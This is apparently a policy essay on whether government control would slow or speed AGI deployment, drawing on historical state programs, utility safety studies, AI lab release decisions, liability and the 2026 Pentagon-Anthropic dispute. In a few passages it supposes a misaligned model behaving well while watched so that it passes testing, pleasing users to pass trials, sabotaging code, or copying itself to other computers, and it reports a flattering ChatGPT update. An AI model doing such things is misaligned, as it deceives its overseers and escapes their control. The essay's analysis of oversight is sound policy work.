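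Datacenters have drawn public attention to AI, much as sonic booms drew attention to supersonic airliners. If one town bans a datacenter, the developer may build it in another. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer, which would slow the training of new models. A possible drawback is that a lab with too few chips might serve fewer customers in order to keep doing research.

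So far, public opinion has changed local building rules and the makeup of Congress more than federal policy on the pace of AI. Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, although 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he handles AI. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end his state's tax exemption for datacenters, and that Gina Hinojosa, its next governor, had called for a temporary halt to building them. Neither proposal covers what a lab may train or whom it may supply. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, could pass a law on training or supply, but Trump can veto it until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

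## Bureaucratic delay in state technology programs

State programs often run late even when no voter, legislator or president wants them to. The American atomic bomb program ran late for its first two years, although its scientists feared that Germany was ahead.

### The uranium committee

President Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Lyman Briggs, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it. On November 1, the committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments on chain reactions. The Army and Navy provided the first money, $6,000, in February 1940. In April, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, the members were willing to proceed only on a small scale, a step or two at a time.

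That June, the committee moved into a new research organization under Vannevar Bush, an engineer with direct access to the President. Bush could pay for research without asking the armed forces, but he deferred to their views on security and barred foreign-born scientists from the committee. The rule excluded Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, three Hungarian refugees who had attended the committee's first meeting and were among the strongest advocates of a bomb program.

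In July 1941, a British committee code-named MAUD reported that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, which could be ready in roughly two years. Nobody in Washington replied for weeks, so the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew there to ask why. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) quotes Oliphant's complaint that Briggs had put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Briggs may have caused less delay than this story suggests, because Bush received a draft through his London office that same July and briefed Roosevelt on October 9, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010).

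Briggs's committee moved slowly because its members doubted that a bomb was possible, not because they feared what one would do. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiments they paid for, had the same doubts. Some of their slowness was a fair response to thin evidence, since nobody showed that plutonium could fuel a bomb until 1941. An American review that May, which disappointed Bush, concluded that a bomb could not be ready before 1945, while the British estimate implied 1943. The American estimate proved right, even though the government went on to spend more than $2 billion.

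### The Army takes over

The Army took charge of construction in the summer of 1942, and at first it was slow too. Colonel James Marshall put off buying a site in Tennessee, though the scientists wanted it immediately. On September 17, the Army gave command of the project to Leslie Groves. Within two days, he moved to acquire the site and got the project a higher priority for scarce materials.

The Manhattan Project's speed depended on more than military control. Its director, General Leslie Groves, had the President's backing, almost unlimited money and a single goal, and secrecy spared him most of the political bargaining that a peacetime program involves.

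Groves also skipped steps that engineers use to catch mistakes. In November 1942, he and his colleagues decided to build full-size plants for three unproven processes without pilot plants first, and Gosling writes that this led to repeated shutdowns. On December 1, the day before Fermi achieved the first chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium production.

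Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge, had Fermi's reactor built under a stadium in the middle of Chicago without telling Groves. Construction was already under way when Groves found out, and he and several scientists spent only a few days satisfying themselves that the reactor posed little danger.

### The JEDI cloud contract

The Pentagon had no such freedom when it tried to buy cloud computing in peacetime. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was meant to store and process classified data and support the military's use of AI. The contract could have been worth $10 billion over ten years. According to Euronews (2021), the Pentagon wanted a single supplier because it thought that would be the fastest way to deploy the system. Many of the dates below come from the Euronews timeline.

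| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | The Pentagon announces its plan |
| July 26, 2018 | It requests final bids and expects to choose a winner in September |
| August 2018 to July 2019 | Oracle challenges the single-supplier plan and loses |
| October 25, 2019 | The Pentagon chooses Microsoft |
| November 2019 | Amazon sues |
| February 13, 2020 | A court stops work on the contract |
| September 4, 2020 | The Pentagon reviews the bids and chooses Microsoft again |
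| July 6, 2021 | It cancels the contract |
| December 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle win the replacement |

Federal law generally makes agencies hold an open competition for contracts and lets losing bidders challenge the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Amazon's Protest of DoD's JEDI Cloud Computing Contract* (2020) explains that judges give officials a lot of leeway in these cases. Amazon's challenge to the Pentagon's JEDI contract nevertheless stopped the work within three months. Amazon argued that officials had misjudged the bids and that President Trump, who had often attacked its founder, Jeff Bezos, had interfered. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence of interference but could not question White House witnesses freely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cancels disputed JEDI cloud contract with Microsoft* (2021).

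The Pentagon took another 17 months to arrange the replacement, by its own count (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). In all, it needed more than five years to buy a service that companies were selling to other customers throughout. The lawsuits were about who should get the contract, not whether the system was dangerous, so the delay did not make the system safer.

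The Pentagon chose a single supplier to move faster, which gave every other bidder a strong reason to sue. A president who picked one company to build AGI would create the same problem, unless the other companies got a place in the project, as they do in *AI 2027*.

### Twelve years for a weapon

JEDI was quick compared with weapons programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programs' schedules now average just over 12 years from start to first usable capability. The average excludes six programs that have not yet set a new delivery date, so the true figure is probably higher. One software-heavy program, a new control system for GPS satellites, had taken 13 years and cost more than $7 billion when the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended canceling it in late 2025.

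The Pentagon also has a fast track for programs that should finish within five years. Of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technologies that weren't ready. GAO found that several of them made little progress and recommends developing immature technologies separately. Trump ordered faster buying in April 2025, and the Pentagon published a new strategy that November, but similar earlier reforms had little effect on delivery times.

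These figures probably overstate how slow a state AGI project would be. Submarines need shipyards, whereas a government that took over the AI labs would start with working models, datacenters and staff. JEDI is a closer comparison, and even five years is long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the U.S. government helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. Vaccines had usually taken about a decade, and the fastest, for mumps, took four years. The government's program, Operation Warp Speed, began in May, and the Food and Drug Administration authorized vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna in December.

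The state mainly took over the financial risk. It ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, paid for factories and large trials, and used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine makers' supply orders priority. Army officers organized the logistics. The companies kept control of their designs and factories and decided when to apply for authorization, although government scientists had helped design Moderna's vaccine. Pfizer took no federal money for development but accepted a $1.95 billion order, payable only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

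Most of the time savings came from running steps in parallel. Factories made doses while the large trials were still running, and the government would have thrown the doses away if the trials had failed. Companies also started large trials based on early results from small ones, and ran some animal studies alongside the first human tests.

COVID-19 vaccine developers still ran large trials. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer about 44,000, and roughly half of each group received a placebo. The FDA wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants. It kept this rule despite White House resistance, and the rule made authorization before the November 2020 election practically impossible. AstraZeneca's American trial paused for more than six weeks after a volunteer fell ill.

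Delays returned once the vaccines were ready. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but only about 3 million got a first dose. State and local health departments had to give the injections but had received little money to prepare.

Some writers want the same approach for AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) proposes that the government set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the labs from spies. It predicts that this would produce, within a year, an AI able to do ten years of AI research in one. But the proposal gives no agency the FDA's power to refuse approval, which kept Warp Speed from simply rushing vaccines out. Testing would also be harder than it was for vaccines, since a misaligned AI might behave well for two months because it knew that people were watching.

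### Sources of delay in an AGI project

A security clearance can take months, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who may never get one. A state project that required clearances could lose some of its best people at the start, as the uranium committee did. Others might leave because they dislike secrecy or military work.

Under soft nationalization, government pay would be a problem mainly for hiring the officials who test AGI, because the researchers who build it would stay on company payrolls. Most federal salaries are capped below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay senior researchers several times that. Testing could therefore fall behind development.

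Divided authority can slow a decision even when every office has enough staff. In the first months of Army control of the Manhattan Project, nobody could settle disputes between the officers and the scientists, so the project struggled to get scarce materials. An AGI project might need agreement from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce and Energy Departments and the White House.

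### The office that tests AI models

The main federal office for testing AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small unit of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of $15 million for this year, which includes part of a loan, and reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

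In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. MeriTalk reported that his successor, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months, and by November the center still had no permanent director. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on September 30, lists all six of the center's teams as not hiring. Outside AI, most of the weapons programs that answered GAO's questions also reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing staff they had lost.

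Transformer writes that many people rank the center's employees among the strongest technical staff in Washington, but nobody has to listen to them. They apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced it off the market in June, yet their results seem to have had little influence on that decision. The Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had more influence. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models that summer list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American center found.

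In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A shorter chain of command could speed up decisions, but critics quoted by ABC News worry that it could also let politicians soften the center's findings.

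### What happens when the testers fall behind

Whether a staff shortage delays an AI model's release depends on what the rules let companies do while the testers are busy. Suppose companies finish three powerful models a month and an agency can test only two. If every release needs the agency's approval, the backlog grows by one model a month, and after a year a new model has to wait about six months. If companies may release their models after 30 days, tested or not, no backlog forms, but one model in three reaches the public untested. The White House's voluntary 30-day framework is closer to the second rule. Under either rule, companies could use untested models internally.

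### Friction as a brake

Some people who worry about AI may welcome a slow bureaucracy, because even accidental delay gives outside researchers time to find flaws, and a government that can't act quickly can't rush an AGI into military use. This argument is reasonable before a system is in use but weaker afterward, when the same bureaucracy slows the engineers who protect the system's weights, the testers who look for misalignment and the officials who have to approve a fix. Delay also uses up the country's lead, whether or not anyone learns from it.

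A president can remove much of the delay in an emergency. Procurement law already has exceptions for urgent needs, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy lets officials waive many of the department's internal rules. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both moved quickly, in part by spending heavily to avoid waiting, but Warp Speed had to meet the standards of an outside regulator, the FDA, while the Manhattan Project had no such regulator. If an AGI project relied on paperwork to keep it careful, an emergency order could remove that safeguard along with the delay.

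Bureaucracy would slow research even less if the research were automated, because AI researchers need neither salaries nor security clearances. Delays would then affect human inspectors far more than the research they check. At the 50-fold speed-up that OpenBrain reaches in *AI 2027*, an inspector who waited two weeks for clearance would miss almost two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

Bureaucratic delay is most likely to lower risk when it postpones the use of a finished system, someone spends the time testing it, and nobody else can go ahead in the meantime. The last condition is often not met. British scientists kept working on the atomic bomb while Briggs's committee hesitated, and their report revived the American program. A foreign rival might build AGI first if a government were slow to build it. If the government were slow only to test AGI, someone else would do the testing,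 perhaps a more capable foreign institute but more often the company that wants to sell the model.

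## Commercial incentives and caution

A company that tests its own model has a reason to look hard for dangerous faults only if missing them would hurt its business. People who expect state control to speed up deployment assume that it would, because a state takeover can remove commercial pressure to be cautious only if that pressure exists. Studies of power plants and water utilities give some idea of how owners respond to such pressure. AI companies' release decisions are more direct evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

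### Nuclear plants under commercial owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so an idle reactor did them little financial harm. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared the new owners would cut corners on safety.

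Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the nuclear reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected every reactor. The measures were fires, unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced much more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that both results arose because a running reactor was very profitable, so owners maintained it well to avoid the long shutdowns that follow a safety incident.

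Lei and Tsai (2019) disputed the safety gains in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. They corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. It seems fairly safe to say that commercial pressure did not make these reactors noticeably more dangerous, but whether it made them safer is much less certain.

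The sales are also weaker evidence about state ownership than they seem. As Benson (2019) points out in *Unbundling the Atom*, the sellers were called "public utilities" because of the service they provided, and most were private companies. Hausman was therefore mainly comparing private owners whose income was secure with private owners whose income was at risk. A nationalized AI lab would have something in common with the first group, since taxpayers would cover its costs whether or not its models were in use.

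Benson extended the comparison to reactors around the world and found clear gains in reliability only in the United States and Canada. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but Hausman's explanation depends on owners working harder to keep their reactors running, and competition apparently had little of that effect in most countries. An earlier study that Benson cites had credited France's national monopoly with making its reactors more reliable than American ones, because lessons from one plant could be applied to others of the same design. But from 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92 percent of the time and French ones 73 percent.

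Hausman adds that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, a safety incident might not cost the owner much. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) gives some evidence that scrutiny matters. Reactors that had a longer review before getting an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events. The link held after many statistical controls, but it doesn't prove that the review caused the improvement. If it did, some of the delay that builders complained about was useful, because inspectors spent it examining the reactor. AI companies have no equivalent of a nuclear regulator, so Hausman's finding may not apply to them.

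### Public utilities and environmental law

A better test of state ownership is whether governments obey the rules they set for everyone. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares government-owned and private American facilities of the same kind. Its air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. Its drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89 percent of them.

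| Outcome | Publicly owned compared with similar private facilities | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Broke air pollution rules during the year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air pollution violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Punished after breaking air rules | About 1% less likely | No |
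| Fined after breaking air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after breaking water rules | 3% less likely | No |

Compliance differs most in testing and reporting, which managers control almost entirely, whereas contaminated water may result from a polluted river. A state AGI project would have a similar duty to run safety tests and report the results honestly.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a city's managers need elected officials to approve higher water bills. Fining a city takes money from the same people the rule is supposed to protect. A regulator also can't close a public agency as it can a company. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the Navy out of business. Public agencies also have allies in legislatures.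 The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

The differences are real but fairly small. About 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals had a serious violation in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, the difference was no longer significant, perhaps because the facilities were too varied to compare. Public hospitals may also face harder conditions than private ones, although the study controlled for local poverty and income. An earlier study of water systems concluded that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro dispute that reading of its results. Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple argument for privatization, which can reduce accountability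 in other ways, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

Older evidence supports this. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act and accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of it. They rank the Energy Department's nuclear sites, such as Hanford, as the country's worst hazardous waste problems.

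The hospitals and water utilities weren't trying to beat a foreign rival, so the figures can't show how a government would behave in an arms race. But they do suggest that a federal safety agency would have less power over a federal AGI project than over a company. The agency might have almost as little power over a nominally private lab that the armed forces depended on, because closing the lab would hurt the government too.

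### Google's chatbot and the rush after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021. Some of its engineers wanted to release it publicly, but executives held it back, and two of its leading researchers left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022, Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations. OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. At a staff meeting two weeks later, Google's leaders said that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's, since people rely on its search engine for correct answers.

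Google's caution did slow deployment here, since it knew the risks, had a working product and chose to wait. But the risks it had in mind were mostly false or offensive answers, and it also had a financial reason to wait, because a good chatbot might have drawn people away from the search advertisements that provided most of its revenue.

Commercial caution gave way within weeks of a competitor's success. Google declared an internal emergency and opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The New York Times later reported that two employees responsible for reviewing AI products had tried to stop the launch. In February, Bard had made an error about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Many investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft,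 which had just presented its own chatbot, so the loss gave Google a reason to hurry and not only a reason to be careful.

Soon after its launch, Microsoft's chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. The embarrassment led Microsoft to limit conversations to five exchanges ten days after the launch, but the company kept the product available and gradually relaxed the limit.

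OpenAI's testing periods suggest a similar change. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months evaluating and adjusting it before release. Staff had about a week for the main safety tests of GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024, according to the Washington Post. GPT-4o was a smaller advance and may have needed less testing, but some employees complained that the company had set the launch date before the tests began.

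Customers can't be relied on to slow deployment when they like what harms them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but ordinary users in trials preferred the new version, and the company released it. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later, after a public outcry. A misaligned AI that was good at pleasing people could pass the same kind of trial, and the public might find its faults much harder to notice.

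### Anthropic's restraint and its abandoned pledge

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in holding models back. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid setting off a race, which OpenAI then did a few months later. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

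The clearest recent example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies and organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a tool as good. A company interested only in next quarter's sales would probably have sold the model more widely.

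Anthropic had some commercial reasons for restraint too. Its business customers would have been among the victims of any wave of hacking, and the announcement advertised how capable the model was. The decision is no less useful as evidence, because commercial incentives restrain a company by making caution profitable. But these reasons suggest that Anthropic might be less careful about a danger its customers didn't share or couldn't see. The limits applied to outsiders and did not prevent Anthropic from using Mythos in its own research.

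Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally two months before the Mythos announcement. Its original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first. No public record shows that the promise halted a training run. The promise did make the company prepare, and in May 2025 Anthropic released a new model with stronger protections against helping people build biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

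Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. This argument is serious because a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But under these conditions, the promise to delay would have lapsed when several companies were close together and the evidence of danger was still disputed, the situation in which people most wanted it. OpenAI had adopted a similar escape clause in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

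Both Anthropic decisions fit the idea that a company's caution depends on its lead over rivals. Anthropic had less to lose by holding back Mythos because no rival was yet selling an equally capable model. Google's caution also lasted only until another company had a popular chatbot. A state project's caution might also depend on its lead.

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution, through what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible while researchers are scarce and can easily change employers. Changing employers would be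 harder if a merger left only one project to work for.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Lawsuits are the best available test of whether liability restrains AI companies. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, claiming that its chatbot had contributed to his death. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. That November, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle this and several similar cases. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging among other things that it had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to get ahead of Google. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

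Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has industry-leading protections for young people and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

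These cases show that liability can change a product, although bad publicity and the threat of new laws also put pressure on the companies. But liability worked slowly. Character.AI restricted teenagers' conversations about 21 months after the boy's death and 13 months after the lawsuit, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. The changes also dealt with particular features and users, and no plaintiff in these cases was asking a company to train its next model more slowly.

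Nationalization would remove much of the pressure from lawsuits, which is already weak. Florida can sue OpenAI under state consumer protection law, but a federal lab would have much of the legal immunity that protected the government from lawsuits over nuclear tests. Soft nationalization might have a similar effect on military products, because American courts often protect contractors who build to the government's specifications.

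### Internal deployment

Most commercial pressure to be cautious depends on people outside the company, such as customers who cancel subscriptions, journalists who report embarrassing answers, and injured people who sue. When a lab uses a model only to write code and run experiments, customers don't see what it does, and outsiders usually have no injury to sue over. The lab also benefits immediately from faster research. Strong pressure against public release can even make internal deployment more attractive, because it frees chips that would have served customers.

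Some commercial pressures encourage caution inside a lab. A misaligned model that sabotages code harms its owner first, so a company has a selfish reason to monitor it. But the company's loss may be small compared with the total damage if the model copies itself to other computers, and monitoring slows the research that the model was supposed to speed up. Employees may be a stronger check, because they can see what customers can't and can object, resign or talk to journalists. A government that required these employees to hold security clearances would be better protected against spies, but it would weaken the only commercial check that works well inside a lab.

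### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has, so once the possible harm exceeds the company's value, the deterrent from liability stops growing with the harm. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model now, but the release has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, 20 times the gain. But the disaster would cost the company at most its own value, an expected loss of $10 billion. Releasing the model therefore leaves the company about $40 billion better off in expectation, even if courts make it pay everything it can.

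If the disaster cost only $500 billion, the company could pay for all of it. Its expected loss would be $5 billion, the same as society's, and liability would work as intended. Liability therefore works worst for the harms that people worry about most with AGI, such as a disaster that killed almost everyone and left no plaintiff, court or company.

Hausman concedes that a nuclear company's private reasons for safety are inadequate when it won't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Nuclear power has had this problem for decades. American law requires reactor owners to arrange a fixed amount of cover for an accident and limits their liability beyond that. The required amount was about $660 million when Dubin and Rothwell (1987) examined the law's incentives in *Preparing for the Improbable*, and it has since risen to many billions. In Japan, where the law set no such limit, the government estimated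 in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion. The plant's owner could not have paid that, and the state had taken control of the company in 2012.

Insurers could correct some of this by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. But they have little past data for pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and in late 2025 several asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions protect insurers, but they restrain an AI company only if the company itself, its investors or the law requires insurance.

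A government can tax a whole country, so it could compensate victims of larger disasters than any company could, though neither could compensate anyone for human extinction. The government would first have to accept responsibility, which the United States took 39 years to do for people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests.

### The labs ask the government for help

In 2026, many people in the industry said publicly that their companies could not slow down alone. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day or so and that they included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki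 (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). The programmer Willison later counted 1,324 signatories and describes their concern as intense competitive pressure.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if that became necessary, but the statement did not commit their employers to anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement did not call for a pause.

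Amodei has been more specific. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions with a slow-moving talking tree from *The Lord of the Rings*. He wanted the White House's order of June 2 to go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay proposes a law with five elements:

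1. Companies would have to assess their models' risks.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each lab, with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself with little human involvement.
5. The government would help to govern the pace of the most advanced development, with the power to block dangerous training.

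The speed limit is the most relevant proposal here because it applies to internal deployment, over which customers and courts have little influence. A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version voluntarily, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 may roughly indicate how much longer the company would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too. The 14-day wait may also just be a cautious first trial.

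On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on those limits and to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. An agreement among companies would need some way to deal with a lab that refused to join or cheated. Competing companies that agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust challenges, which is another reason they might need the government's approval.

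Critics see self-interest in these appeals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that serve its interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that dominant firms often want regulation because it protects their market share. Audits and resident evaluators would take a larger share of a startup's budget than of Anthropic's, and a law that slowed everyone could preserve the current leaders' positions. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside his company.

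The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Fixed compliance costs do favor large companies, unless the law exempts small ones. But a speed limit on stronger models would restrict the leading labs first and give their competitors time to catch up. A company that wanted only to keep its lead would have little reason to propose such a limit, unless it expected the law to pass without it. A rule can also reduce the danger while benefiting the companies that ask for it, so their motives don't settle whether Congress should adopt it.

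The value of the appeals as evidence depends on what the companies do without a law. Signing a letter cost nobody any revenue, and the labs kept training new models while their leaders called for restraint. Still, executives who admit that competition prevents them from being careful enough weaken their own case for being left alone. Their admission supports one premise of the argument that state control slows deployment, which is that a single authority could make every American lab wait at once. However, the executives are asking for a regulator to do this, not for state ownership.

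They also expect that authority to have rivals. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. A government that accepted his whole argument would slow the American labs only as far as it thought their lead over China allowed.

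## Military use and public release in the United States in 2026

In 2026, the Trump administration pressed the armed forces to adopt AI faster while restricting the public's access to some of the newest models. In February, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what soldiers could do with its models, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreigners access to two new models.

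### The January strategy

On January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told his commanders that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He expected them to share his judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

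Hegseth did not define alignment. If he meant what AI researchers mean, he was telling the armed forces to accept systems that might be misaligned. But he may have meant only that the Pentagon's many offices need not all agree before acting. Elsewhere in the memo, he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only to mean consistency with other policies. The first reading is natural in a document about AI, but the sentence alone is weak evidence.

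Hegseth's orders called for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. One project would give leading models to all three million civilian and military staff, at every classification level. Another would develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war." In a speech that month, reported by Air University, he said the Pentagon now treated such barriers as operational risks.

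In the public part of the memo, Hegseth asked for figures on deployment speed, usage and effects on missions, but not specifically on errors or accidents. The strategy is some evidence of a willingness to take risks, because he acknowledged that haste is risky and still chose it over the existing reviews. However, the strategy is a general instruction, and the Pentagon's slow procurement may weaken its effect. His officials also can't waive requirements that Congress has written into law.

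### The demand for all lawful uses

Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic would not accept that language. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the company's lawsuits, recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That fall, during talks about a wider rollout, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude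 could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He did have alternatives, and Annett and Giordano describe plans to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on the Pentagon's classified networks.

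Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would bar it from working with the Pentagon or its partners and label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

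Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He formally applied the label in early March, under two laws.

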